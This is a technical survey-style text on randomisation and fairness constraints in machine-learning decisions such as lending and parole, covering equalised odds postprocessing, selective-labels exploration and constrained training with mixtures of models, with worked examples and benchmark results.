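
The strength of the objection also depends on whether places are scarce. If a company can interview only 50 people, a place it denies to someone in A can go to someone in B, so somebody benefits. The objection is strongest for loans or medical tests, where accepting one person does not use up another's place.

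A more direct solution is to set a minimum. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a baseline for each group, which rules out levelling down the better-off group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* proposes minimum rates instead of equal rates. However, *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that equalising the share of people above some minimum can lower that share in every group.

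The last row of the table applies equalised odds together with a floor of 80% for repayers. To match the rate at which defaulters in B get loans, the lender has to make 30 additional bad loans in A, which is hard to justify as being in anyone's interest. Under equal opportunity alone, with the same floor, the lender keeps its old cut-off in A and lowers the one in B. Its utility is 161.5, all 640 repayers in A keep their loans, and no one's loan is decided by lottery.

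### Adjusting yes-or-no predictions

When an institution has only a yes-or-no prediction for each person, Hardt and colleagues' method needs four probabilities: the chance of acceptance after a "yes" and after a "no" in each group. The lender chooses the four that cost it least while equalising both rates. This is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. In the example, the lender accepts applicants with a "yes" with probability 0.75 in group A and 1 in group B, and rejects everyone with a "no".

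Tang and Zhang prove that if the original predictions carry some information about the outcome, this method always finds a rule that satisfies equalised odds and is still informative. But the result can never be better than the original predictions for the weakest group, and it may be worse than necessary. A lender that has kept only the yes-or-no predictions for B cannot move to a looser cut-off, because it no longer knows who just missed the old one. Its utility stays at 160.5 when 166.2 was possible. Tang and Zhang show that imposing the constraint during training, with all the features available, does at least as well as adjusting the predictions afterwards.

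Starting from the scores avoids this loss. Hardt and colleagues prove that the best rule under equalised odds needs only the exact score and the group. For an estimated score, they bound the extra loss by about 2.8 times the largest error in any of the rates the cut-offs produce.

The lender also needs to know which group each person belongs to. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, examine what happens if some group labels are wrong in the data used to calculate the four probabilities but correct when the lender makes its decisions. Suppose that a random 20% of the labels are wrong in both groups. Each labelled group then contains some members of the other, so the groups look more alike than they are. The lender measures true positive rates of about 77% and 66%, instead of the actual 80% and 60%. It therefore accepts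 85% of the people above the cut-off in A, instead of the correct 75%. The gap in acceptance rates between the groups shrinks from 20 percentage points to 8 among repayers, and from 5 to about 2 among defaulters.

Awasthi and colleagues prove that the method never widens either gap under two conditions. First, among people with the same true group and outcome, mislabelling must be unrelated to the prediction. This is plausible if, say, someone guesses race from surnames and the prediction uses only income. Second, the two groups' mislabelling rates must add up to no more than 100%, both among repayers and among defaulters. The second condition is lenient, but if either fails, the adjusted rule can be less fair than the original. In one of their counterexamples, the second condition fails only narrowly.

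Wrong labels usually do not reduce accuracy, because they lead the method to change fewer decisions. Awasthi and colleagues first conjectured that they never do, then found exceptions. Their proof covers only a balanced population, in which all four combinations of group and outcome are equally common and have the same mislabelling rate.

### Mixing rules from a restricted family

Suppose a lender may choose only between two scorecards, neither of which satisfies demographic parity.

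| Rule | Utility | Accepted in A | Accepted in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 6 | 30% | 50% |
| Rule 1 with probability 1/3, otherwise rule 2 | 7.33 | 40% | 40% |

The mixture satisfies parity because the two rules favour different groups. Rule 1 favours A by 40 points and rule 2 favours B by 20, so using rule 2 twice as often cancels the difference. The lender has to draw a rule separately for each applicant. If it drew once and applied the result to everybody, the acceptance rates for A and B would be either 60% and 20% or 30% and 50%.

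The lottery's advantage comes entirely from the restriction. With continuous scores and a separate cut-off for each group, the lender would earn at least as much without a lottery.

Randomising can also increase utility when all groups must share one cut-off, even if one of the available cut-offs is fair. Suppose that a cut-off of 0.9 favours B by 10 points and has a utility of 9, while a cut-off of 0.7 favours A by 10 points and has a utility of 20. A cut-off of 0.85 satisfies parity exactly and has a utility of 12. Tossing a fair coin to choose between 0.9 and 0.7 also satisfies parity, but has a utility of 14.5. If every shared cut-off favours the same group, no mixture of them can achieve parity, except by accepting everyone with the same probability.

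A mixture needs few rules if there are few constraints. If the lender uses all three cut-offs, it can take some probability away from 0.85 and divide it equally between 0.9 and 0.7. Parity still holds, and utility rises steadily with the probability moved, so the lender should continue until it no longer uses 0.85. Any mixture with more rules than necessary allows a similar shift that preserves all the constraints and does not reduce utility, and this shift can continue until one rule has zero probability.

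The probabilities must add up to 1 and satisfy each fairness equation, so the best mixture needs at most one more rule than there are equations. Demographic parity between two groups is one equation, so two rules are enough. Equalised odds is two equations, so a single lottery covering both groups needs up to three rules. Some training algorithms return mixtures of dozens of models, far more than the constraints require.

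Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, were early to study such mixtures, which they call random ensembles and compare to courts that assign each case to a random judge. If every rule in a mixture satisfies demographic parity, so does the mixture. The same holds for equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, but not for equal shares of good outcomes among the people accepted.

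They also show that unfair rules can combine into a fair one without using gender as a feature. In one example, the first rule accepts two thirds of the women and no men, and the second accepts a third of the men and no women. Using the first rule with probability one third and the second with probability two thirds accepts two ninths of each group on average.

In another example, the lender has one feature and may use only a single cut-off on it, in either direction. The women with the good outcome have the lowest values and the men with the good outcome have the highest. The only fair cut-offs accept everyone or no one, and they are right 50% of the time. A coin toss between a rule that accepts the low end and one that accepts the high end treats both groups equally and is right 75% of the time. A rule with two cut-offs could accept both ends, which would accept half of each group and make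 no errors. The coin toss therefore recovers only part of the accuracy lost by allowing just one cut-off.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that mixtures might also be fairer *within* a group. Suppose two rules each accept half the women, but different halves. Under either rule alone, half the women have no chance of being accepted, whereas choosing between the rules by a coin toss gives every woman a 50% chance. The usual group measures do not capture this difference.

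### What group-blind rules can reach

A group-blind lender can still use features that are more common in one group. Let q(x) be the probability that a person with features x belongs to group A, and let s_A and s_B be the groups' shares of all applicants. Accepting a person with features x changes the gap in acceptance rates in proportion to q(x)/s_A − (1 − q(x))/s_B. If the lender puts a price t on that gap, it should accept the person when the score exceeds

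c + t · (q(x)/s_A − (1 − q(x))/s_B)

The cut-off therefore varies from person to person. Agarwal and Deshpande credit Menon and Williamson with the general result that the best group-blind rules under demographic parity and equal opportunity have this form.

If the features reveal everyone's group, q(x) is always 0 or 1, and the lender uses the same two cut-offs as a lender that sees the group directly. If the features contain no information about the group, the term in brackets is zero and the acceptance rates are already equal. Most real cases fall in between, and the lender loses more by enforcing parity than it would if it could use the group directly. It may reject some members of B because their files resemble those of members of A.

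A lottery is useful here only for people exactly at their personal cut-off, so blindness alone gives no more reason to randomise than demographic parity did. The lender needs to randomise when it cannot vary the cut-off with x.

A lender that sees only a single score for each applicant has fewer options. Suppose every shared cut-off accepts a larger share of A than of B. Any rule that gives higher scorers at least as good a chance as lower scorers is a mixture of shared cut-offs, possibly including the rules that accept everyone or no one. All such rules therefore favour A, except a lottery with the same odds for everybody. To achieve parity in any other way, the lender would have to give some lower scorers better odds than some higher scorers.

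## Proofs: deterministic rules stop learning when rejected people yield no data

A lender estimates its applicants' scores from past loans, so it has no outcomes for anyone an earlier rule refused. Parole boards have the same problem with prisoners they don't release, and employers with candidates they turn down. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. It can give the lender a reason to randomise even if no scores are tied.

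### What an old rule leaves in the data

In this invented example, with costs of c = 0.7, the old rule accepts only people with a long credit history.

| Credit history | Applicants | Would repay | Accepted by the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 500 | 450 (90%) | 500 |
| Short | 300 | 240 (80%) | 0 |
| None | 200 | 80 (40%) | 0 |

The lender's utility is 450 − 350 = 100. Accepting the people with a short history as well would raise it to 130, but the lender cannot learn this from its records.

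Kilbertus and colleagues write down the distribution that such records follow. If π₀(x, z) is the probability that the old rule accepts an applicant, and a is the share of all applicants it accepts, then:

P₀(x, z, y) = P(y | x, z) · π₀(x, z) · P(x, z) / a

The first factor is the true repayment rate among people with the same file, which the old rule does not change. The rule changes only how often each kind of file appears in the data, and files with π₀ = 0 never appear, however much data comes from that rule.

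The formula assumes that the old rule used only x and z. If a loan officer also interviewed applicants and kept no notes, the people accepted with a given file may be better risks than those refused with the same file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also shows that, with such hidden information, the data only narrow the achievable combinations of fairness and accuracy to a range. To determine them exactly, the paper assumes that acceptance is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same file, and that every kind of file has an acceptance probability clearly above zero. A lender can guarantee both conditions by drawing lots with known odds.

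### Learning from a strict rule's records

Kilbertus and colleagues' Proposition 1 is about a lender that chooses the threshold rule with the highest score in its own records, where the score is utility minus a penalty for unequal treatment of the groups. If the old rule refused a whole set of people worth accepting, at least one of the rules that score highest in the records is worse than the best rule for the whole population.

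In the example, the lender's records contain no people with a short history, so a new rule that accepts them and one that refuses them get the same result on those records. Both can tie for the best result, and the lender has no basis for choosing the better one.

The lender may still choose well under the proposition, because a model that extrapolates from long histories to short ones may be right by luck. The proof assumes that the best rule accepts everyone with a score above c. This is correct without a fairness penalty, but a penalty can raise one group's cut-off above c. The argument still works if each group's own cut-off replaces c.

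To illustrate the problem, Kilbertus and colleagues simulated a new bank using the American credit scores from Hardt and colleagues' study. The bank broke even if 70% of its loans were repaid, and it started with a fixed cut-off between 500 and 800. For each starting cut-off, they sampled 10,000 scores from a population of 80% white and 20% black applicants. They fitted a logistic regression to the repayment data and had the bank accept everyone whose predicted repayment probability was above 70%. They tested this new rule on a million sampled applicants.

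Starting cut-offs of 650 or more led to rules that satisfied demographic parity but were almost useless to the bank. Both results probably occurred because nearly everyone with such a high score repays, so the model is trained on few defaults and may give almost all applicants the same decision.

More lenient starting cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal rules. This is hard to reconcile with Kilbertus and colleagues' remark that it does not matter how low a deterministic bank sets its first cut-off. If repayment rises with the score and the first cut-off is below the best one, the bank rejects nobody worth accepting, and Proposition 1 does not apply. The bank can check and adjust its cut-off without randomising. If fewer than 70% of the borrowers just above the cut-off repay, it is low enough, and if more do, the bank can lower it a little and check again.

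The check relies on a single score that ranks applicants correctly. With many features, the lender may not know which refused applicants to try next.

### Why repeated updating may not help

In Proposition 2, the lender repeatedly updates its rule using data collected under its earlier rules. The first rule refuses everyone the best rule refuses, and some others. The proposition also assumes that the updates are *non-exploring*, meaning that a new rule never accepts anyone the previous rule refused. (The paper's formula reverses the inclusion, but its verbal definition is the one the result needs.) Because the set of refused people starts too large and never shrinks, the lender never reaches the best rule.

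If update t breaks the assumption with probability at most δ_t, the lender still misses the best rule with probability at least 1 minus the sum of the δ_t. With a 1% chance per update, this lower bound falls to zero after 100 updates. The proposition also does not establish how much utility the lender loses by missing the best rule.

The non-exploring assumption contains most of the conclusion, so the result's importance depends on whether real algorithms are non-exploring. Kilbertus and colleagues point to algorithms that change a rule only when it makes errors on the training data. If every accepted borrower repays, such an algorithm finds no errors and keeps the rule. Their corollary requires a rule that makes no errors in the whole population, but without a fairness constraint such a rule is already optimal. The corollary is more useful if one counts errors only among accepted applicants.

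Most lenders do see some defaults, and a logistic regression gives a score to every applicant, including kinds absent from its training data. A lender using it can therefore accept people the old rule refused, though their scores are only guesses. Permanent exclusion is more likely if the lender records every refused applicant as a default. In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) warn against this practice because it would especially harm marginalised groups.

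Other models also produce lock-in. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) find in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* that a lender that starts with a biased dataset and never explores can end up with cut-offs that are too high. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) studies how a system trained on police reports can keep sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, because they discover crime only where they patrol.

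### How an exploring policy fills the gap

An exploring policy gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. Suppose the lender in the example still accepts everyone with a long history, but also accepts each of the others with 10% probability. On average it makes 30 loans to people with a short history, of whom 24 repay, and 20 loans to people with no history, of whom 8 repay. Each of these borrowers represents ten applicants, so the lender counts them ten times. This gives the true numbers of repayers, which are 240 out of 300 and 80 out of 200.

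The same reweighting estimates the utility of any new rule π from the old rule's data. With d₀ = 1 for the people the old rule accepted and 0 for everyone else:

utility of π = E[d₀ · (π(x, z) / π₀(x, z)) · (y − c)]

The average here is over all applicants. Kilbertus and colleagues average over accepted applicants only, which changes the result by a constant factor. The factor does not matter for utility alone, but it differs between groups, so a lender that compares groups this way could see a gap where there is none or miss a real one.

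By Proposition 4, the lender can find the value of the best rule in this way using data from any exploring policy. The proof modifies the best rule to accept, with probability 1/n, each person it would otherwise refuse. As n grows, the modified rule's utility and group acceptance rates approach those of the best rule.

The lottery disappears as the lender approaches the best rule, which is deterministic unless tied scores call for a permanent lottery.

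A policy can explore without making anyone less likely to get a loan. In the example, people with a long history are still certain to be accepted, and everyone else has a better chance than before. The lender and the additional borrowers who default bear the cost.

Proposition 4 concerns exact averages, and estimates from real samples can be far from these averages. With 30 loans to people with a short history, the estimated repayment rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, too large to distinguish 80% from the break-even rate of 70%. After ten rounds of 1,000 applicants, the standard error is about 2 points. Each round of exploring lowers expected utility by 3, for a total loss of 30 over ten rounds, which the improved rule makes up in one round. With an acceptance probability of 1%, the lender would need ten times as many applicants for the same precision.

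Accepting every tenth doubtful applicant yields equally good data if the order in which people apply is unrelated to whether they repay. Publishing the schedule could undermine this condition, since applicants would try to be tenth in line.

### When learning is not worth its cost

Kilbertus and colleagues look for the best final rule, and their objective excludes losses during learning. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) includes them. In Wei's model, the lender cannot tell applicants apart and does not know what share repay. Each applicant counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is slightly below 1.

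Suppose that applicants of a new kind either all repay or all default, and the lender thinks there is a 10% chance that they all repay. With c = 0.7, the first loan has an expected value of 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6. If the borrower repays, each later loan to an applicant of this kind is worth 0.3.

| γ | First loan | Expected value of later loans | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.6 | 2.97 | Accept the first applicant |
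| 0.90 | −0.6 | 0.27 | Refuse everyone, forever |

Wei proves that a lottery never improves on the better of these two decisions. If accepting is worthwhile, a coin toss only delays it, which in the first row would lower the total value from 2.37 to 2.35. If accepting is not worthwhile, any chance of acceptance does harm. The best policy is therefore to accept applicants until the estimated repayment rate falls below a cut-off, and then to stop for good.

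The cut-off starts below c and rises towards it as outcomes accumulate, because the lender learns less from each further outcome. The lender therefore accepts some early applicants whom it would reject if they applied later, which Wei calls a kind of "sequence unfairness".

The result changes if the lender cares only about its undiscounted average utility over an unlimited future. The utility lost to learning then becomes negligible, and Wei proves that the best policies always give applicants some chance of acceptance. This agrees with Kilbertus and colleagues' exploring policies, but it does not justify a lottery, since a lender that always accepts also meets the condition. Wei suggests a simple two-phase alternative in which the lender accepts everyone for a long period that is still a vanishing share of the total time, and then applies a fixed cut-off.

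*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends the discounted case to applicants with finitely many different files. The best solution is to run a separate policy of this kind for each file. This can disadvantage small groups. If only one applicant in ten is of the new kind in the example, the later loans are worth about 0.3 even with γ = 0.99, so the lender never makes the first loan. It would lend to a larger group with the same prospects. A fairness constraint could prevent this, but it would also link the groups' policies, so running them separately might no longer be best.

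Even without discounting, a lender may not have enough time to benefit from randomising. Lee and colleagues point out that in simulations by Kilbertus and colleagues, the randomised strategies overtook the deterministic one only at time step 50.

### Parole decisions and randomly assigned judges

*Decision making with limited feedback* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) does give a reason for true randomness. It treats parole as a version of the "apple tasting" problem, in which a grower learns whether an apple is good only by tasting it, and then cannot sell it. Releasing a prisoner corresponds to tasting, because only release reveals whether the person reoffends.

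Their method starts with a classifier that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend. If it predicts no crime, the board releases the prisoner. Otherwise the board tosses a weighted coin and sometimes releases the prisoner anyway. Suppose that over T cases the classifier would wrongly recommend release M₊ times and wrongly recommend prison M₋ times. The expected number of mistakes is then at most:

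M₊ + 2√(T · M₋)

With 10,000 cases and M₋ = 25, the coin flip releases about 5% of the people the classifier would keep in prison. The second term is then 1,000. The chance that the coin flip overrides the classifier falls as the classifier improves.

The guarantee holds even if an opponent who knows the method chooses the order of the cases. Such an opponent could defeat a fixed schedule by placing uninformative cases wherever the board planned to explore, so the board has to be unpredictable. Kilbertus and colleagues assume that people arrive from a stable population with no opponent, so a fixed schedule is enough in their setting.

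Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that releasing prisoners by coin toss may not be tenable, and suggest that courts already do something similar when they assign cases to judges at random. A prisoner's chance of release is then the average over all the judges. To substitute this for the coin, they assume that the average is close to one half for every kind of case, though they doubt this holds for murderers. Kilbertus and colleagues require only that some judge sometimes releases such people, since otherwise there is no data to learn from.

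Judges also notice things that the records omit, so simply reweighting their decisions can give misleading results. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat differences between decision-makers as an instrumental variable, one that affects who is accepted but not their outcomes. They give conditions under which this reveals a classifier's exact error rate for the whole population, and bounds on that rate otherwise. An institution whose past decision-makers differed enough may therefore need to randomise less.

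### Fairness constraints during learning

Even when outcomes are missing, a lender can always check demographic parity by counting whom it accepts. But equal opportunity depends on how many refused applicants would have repaid, which the lender does not know.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the equal opportunity gap is always zero when measured only among accepted people, which makes the check useless. Every repayer in that sample was accepted, so the acceptance rate among repayers is 100% in every group.

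The lender could instead predict the missing outcomes, but it can then seem fairer to a group than it is if it underestimates how many of the people it refused would repay. Suppose 400 people in a group would repay and the lender accepts 300 of them, or 75%. If its model predicts that only 33 of the refused people would repay, when 100 would, the lender appears to accept 300 of 333 repayers, or 90%.

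Valdrighi and colleagues therefore limit both the measured gap and the possible prediction error. To bound the error, they assume an earlier rule gave everyone who might now be refused some chance of acceptance, which again requires exploring. In their lending simulation, three fairness methods that used only accepted people's outcomes left gaps of 30 to 41 percentage points. Their method reduced the gap to 3 points, but the lender's funds, which started at 1,000, averaged 1,246 instead of about 1,630.

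Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, require nearly equal false positive rates in every round, even while the lender is still learning. Their lender begins by accepting everyone, which makes both groups' false positive rates exactly 100% and provides complete data without randomising decisions. Out of T rounds, this first phase lasts about √T, ignoring constants and logarithms.

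After that, the lender uses mixtures of at most two classifiers, with a small extra probability of acceptance that keeps new data coming in.

The lender makes about √T more errors than the best fair mixture would, and the gap between the groups may exceed the target by about T^(−1/4). Bechavod and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve this trade-off in general. They construct two populations that the lender cannot tell apart until it has seen about 1/g² cases, where g is the permitted gap. Until then, it must use a rule that is fair in both, so it makes extra errors in every round. Halving the permitted gap makes this phase about four times as long.

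The lender may not have to explore among all applicants. Yang and colleagues limit both how often it explores and how far below the current cut-off it goes. They prove that this can still correct a biased estimate if the scores follow a distribution with a single peak, because the lender can then infer something about people it never accepts. Valdrighi and colleagues tested a version of their method that refuses everyone with an acceptance probability below 25%. This violates their own assumption, but the gap in the lending simulation was still only 5 points.

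A lender can also explore more cheaply if it has options besides approving or rejecting an applicant. Yang and colleagues suggest first offering a small loan to applicants the lender is unsure about. Some people will repay a small loan but default on a large one, so the lender learns more slowly, but it loses less money on each mistake.

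## Benchmark experiments: training under constraints returns mixtures of models

A lender with a dataset of known outcomes can build a fairness constraint into the training of its model. The best-known methods for this train many ordinary deterministic models, such as logistic regressions or neural networks, and return a mixture of them, whether or not the lender needs to randomise its decisions.

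### A price on unfairness

These methods turn the constraint into a game between two parts of the training program. The model player picks a model, and the multiplier player sets a Lagrange multiplier, which is the weight of the penalty on unfairness. The model player maximises utility minus the multiplier times the gap in acceptance rates, measured as group A's rate minus group B's. The multiplier player raises the multiplier if the model favours A and lowers it if the model favours B.

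Take again the lender with only two scorecards, rule 1 (utility 10, gap 0.4, favouring A) and rule 2 (utility 6, gap −0.2, favouring B). At a price of t, rule 1 is worth 10 − 0.4t and rule 2 is worth 6 + 0.2t, so rule 1 wins below a price of 6.67 and rule 2 wins above it. Suppose the price starts at 0 and changes after each round by five times the gap:

| Round | Price | Rule 1 is worth | Rule 2 is worth | Choice | Next price |
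|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | Rule 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 9.2 | 6.4 | Rule 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8.4 | 6.8 | Rule 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 7.6 | 7.2 | Rule 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 6.8 | 7.6 | Rule 2 | 7 |
| 6 | 7 | 7.2 | 7.4 | Rule 2 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 7.6 | 7.2 | Rule 1 | 8 |

From round 4 on, the program repeats a cycle of rule 1 once and rule 2 twice. It never settles on either rule, but the average over each cycle is the same fair mixture as before, with a weight of 1/3 on rule 1 and 2/3 on rule 2. The first three rounds put too much weight on rule 1, but their effect on the overall average shrinks as the number of rounds grows. After 30 rounds, rule 1 has a weight of 40% and the average gap is 4 percentage points. After 300 rounds, the weight is 34% and the gap is 0.4 points.

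The averaging works because the penalty is a running total of past gaps. If the penalty stays between 0 and 8 however long the program runs, the gaps must nearly cancel. Changing the penalty in smaller steps would not make the program settle on a fair rule, because even at a penalty of exactly 6.67 the two rules only tie, and both are unfair.

### The reductions algorithm

Agarwal and colleagues apply this idea to any family of models and to several constraints at once. They minimise errors instead of maximising utility. Let Q be a mixture, err(Q) its error rate, g_k(Q) the gap that constraint k measures, and c_k the largest gap it allows. The objective is:

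L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σ λ_k · (g_k(Q) − c_k)

The model player tries to minimise L, and the multiplier player tries to maximise it. The multipliers λ_k are nonnegative and sum to at most B. Limiting the gap in both directions takes two constraints, and the single multiplier in the scorecard example corresponds to the difference between their two multipliers.

Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the prices from a running total θ_k for each constraint: λ_k = B · exp(θ_k) / (1 + Σ exp(θ_j)).
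2. Train the model that minimises L at these prices.
3. Average all the models and all the prices so far. Stop if neither player could improve its result by more than a small amount ν.
4. Otherwise, add a multiple of the new model's g_k − c_k to each θ_k and start again.

The second step is an ordinary classification problem with a weight on each training record. Suppose that the groups are equally large, a mistake costs 1, and the current prices for demographic parity add 0.2 to the cost of accepting someone from A and take 0.2 off for B. The weights are then:

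| Record | Weight in A | Weight in B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Defaulted | 1.2 | 0.8 |

For example, rejecting a repayer from A carries a penalty of 1, but accepting the same person now carries a penalty of 0.2, so classifying this record correctly reduces the penalty by only 0.8. Any standard training program that accepts weights can then train the models. The group affects only the weights, so the finished models do not need it as an input when they make decisions.

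With these weights, a model with exact scores would use a cut-off of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B. The cut-offs shift in opposite directions, as they do in the best fair rule that Zeng and colleagues derived. Each model in the mixture therefore already accounts for the constraint. Averaging is needed only if no single model in the family has both the required rates and a low error.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the mixture comes close to the lowest error any mixture can achieve under the constraints. The proof assumes that the second step always finds the best model. The mixture can still exceed each constraint in training by up to (1 + 2ν)/B, so keeping the excess near one percentage point requires a cap B of about 100. The number of rounds needed grows with the square of B/ν.

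### Acceptance rates have no useful gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the model's parameters a little in the direction that improves the objective. This does not work for an acceptance rate, because the rate jumps when someone crosses the cut-off and is otherwise constant. A tiny change in the parameters usually moves nobody across the cut-off, so the rate stays the same.

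The usual remedy is to replace the acceptance rate with a smooth substitute. If the model accepts everyone with an output f above 0, the "hinge" substitute counts each applicant as 1 + f, or as 0 if 1 + f is negative. Applicants with outputs of 3 and 0.5 then count as 4 and 1.5, although each adds one acceptance to the true rate. Training that constrains the substitute can therefore violate the true constraint or give up more accuracy than that constraint requires.

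Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, point out that only the model's updates need a gradient. Updating the multipliers, which set the penalty for violating each constraint, requires only the size of the violation, which can be computed by counting. Their method therefore trains the model on a differentiable substitute for the true rates but updates the multipliers using the true rates themselves. Once the true rates satisfy a constraint, its multiplier stops rising, regardless of the substitute's value.

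Because the two players now have different objectives, the usual equilibrium of such a game is hard to find. Cotter and colleagues prove that a weaker equilibrium is enough if the player that sets the penalties for violating constraints uses a more demanding update. In hindsight, that player must have little to gain from replacing every instance of one of its choices with another. The resulting mixture nearly satisfies the true constraints, but its error is guaranteed to be close only to that of the best model satisfying the stricter substitute constraints.

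After training, a linear program computes the best weights for the saved models. It keeps at most one more model than there are constraints, by the counting argument for small mixtures. With the two scorecards, it would discard the surplus models from early rounds and set the weights to exactly 1/3 and 2/3.

They tested the method on Adult, a dataset of American census records, with a linear model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Among people who earned that much, the rate of positive predictions for each of four groups (women, men, black people and white people) had to be at least 95% of the overall rate.

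| Training method | Models in the result | Test error | Women's rate, relative to overall | Black people's rate, relative to overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1 | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Both players use the substitute | 100 | 16.3% | 114% | 126% |
| The same, after the linear program | 3 | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Price player uses true rates | 100 | 14.4% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| The same, after the linear program | 3 | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

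When both players used the substitute rates, training overshot the target and the error was 15.5%. Giving the true rates to the player that sets the constraint penalties lowered the error to 14.2%. Both results are mixtures of three models, so the improvement comes from better optimisation, not from randomisation.

### Comparisons with other fairness methods

Agarwal and colleagues used four datasets: Adult (48,842 people), COMPAS (7,918 defendants), a law school dataset (20,649 students) and a Dutch census dataset (60,420 people). The models predicted whether the law students would pass the bar exam and whether the people in the Dutch census had a prestigious occupation. The researchers trained logistic regressions and boosted decision trees on three quarters of each dataset, under demographic parity and equalised odds, and tested them on the rest.

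Under demographic parity, two of the competing methods change the training data. Reweighting weights the records so that group and outcome are unrelated, and relabelling changes the recorded outcomes of people close to the decision boundary. A third method, from Hardt and colleagues, adjusts a finished score and was used under both constraints. The mixture generally matched or beat all three on test data. Relabelling was often both less accurate and less fair than another method, and reweighting often left large fairness gaps. Adjusting the score left almost no measurable gap but sometimes led to more errors. Most methods reduced unfairness with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch data.

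These comparisons provide little evidence about the value of randomisation, because the competing methods also differ from the mixture in how they use the data. Hardt and colleagues' method is itself randomised under equalised odds.

Agarwal and colleagues' grid search is a closer test of whether single models do as well as mixtures. It trains one model for each of a fixed set of penalties on unfairness, and the lender picks the one it prefers. On the training data, grid search sometimes failed to reach the smallest gaps, but on the test data it very closely matched the mixture. However, they drew the test results of both methods as convex envelopes, which connect neighbouring models with straight lines. A lender can reach a point on such a line only by randomising between the models at its ends. The grid-search curve therefore includes some mixing, which weakens the evidence that single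 models do as well.

The computation needed for grid search also grows quickly with the number of constraints. With four groups, it has to vary three Lagrange multipliers for demographic parity and six for equalised odds. Trying ten values of each means training a thousand models for demographic parity and a million for equalised odds.

### Mixtures against single models

Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, examine whether randomised classifiers are necessary by comparing mixtures with two single models from the same kind of training. The first is the last model. They choose the second, the "best" model, by ranking all the saved models separately on training error and on worst constraint violation, then taking the one whose worse rank is closest to the top.

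This table gives the test results on three public datasets when the price player uses the true rates. Each cell gives the error rate, then the violation, which is how many percentage points the rule misses its worst constraint by. A negative violation means that the rule more than meets every constraint.

| Rule | Bank marketing | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 9.4%, 1.5 | 14.3%, 5.6 | 31.1%, 10.8 |
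| All models mixed equally | 9.5%, −0.3 | 14.4%, 2.9 | 32.2%, 5.5 |
| Small mixture from the linear program | 9.5%, 0.2 | 14.3%, 5.6 | 31.7%, 1.1 |
| Best single model | 9.3%, −0.4 | 14.4%, 1.5 | 31.3%, 3.6 |
| Last model | 9.5%, −0.4 | 14.4%, 2.2 | 31.6%, 4.8 |

The bank-marketing model predicts who will sign up for a product, with a demographic parity constraint across five age groups. The other two models have equal opportunity constraints for black people, white people, women and men. In COMPAS, the "positive" prediction is that a defendant will reoffend.

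The small mixture does not beat the best single model on both error and fairness in any of these datasets or in the four Google datasets that Cotter and colleagues also used. It is fairer but makes more errors on COMPAS, and is less fair but makes fewer errors on Adult. When they used a simpler rule for updating the weights on the constraints, which has no theoretical guarantee, the best single model satisfied the constraints on all three public test sets, with error rates of 9.5%, 14.3% and 31.0%. Small differences may partly reflect tuning, because they chose the learning rates separately for each version.

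A single model can do well here, unlike in the scorecard example, probably because gradient descent changes a model only slightly at each step. As training moves from a model that favours A to one that favours B, it passes through many others, some of them nearly fair, whereas there were no options between the two scorecards. The result also agrees with the proofs, in which a lottery has no advantage if files are detailed and the lender may choose any rule.

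Using the last model from training is riskier than using the best one. On COMPAS, error and violation kept swinging during training, much like the price in the first table. When both players used the substitute, the last COMPAS model violated its constraints by 12.8 points on the training data, compared with 11.5 for a model trained without constraints. On the bank data, the last model from the same method always predicted the more common outcome, so it treated all groups equally but was useless for telling cases apart.

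Averaging protects the lender from stopping training at a bad moment, but it also includes the poor early models. That is probably why the equal mixture on COMPAS did worse than both the small mixture and the best single model.

The clearest advantage of mixtures is theoretical. In *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (2019), Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta wrote that every constrained-training algorithm they knew of that came with a guarantee returned a randomised classifier. They also studied ways to convert such a mixture into a fixed rule.

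### Constraints that hold in training and fail on new people

On Adult, the small mixture missed its constraints by 1.8 points on the training data and by 5.6 points on the test data, where it met them no better than an unconstrained model. Cotter and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of black high earners (345 in the training data and 179 in the test data). With 179 people, a measured rate has a standard error of up to 3.7 percentage points, so the test result is uncertain.

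The good COMPAS result for a single model warrants the same caution, because the model met the constraints on the test data with a margin of 0.9 points but missed them by 8 points on a separate set of 612 records. Datasets of this size are too small to show whether a mixture is one or two points fairer than a single model.

Constraint violations increased less between training and test data when the dataset was larger. One of the Google tasks, deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same business, had 19 constraints and 11,560 training records. The small mixture satisfied all 19 constraints in training but missed one by 9 points on the test data. In another task, with 1.28 million training records, the violation rose only from 0 in training to 1.3 points on the test data.

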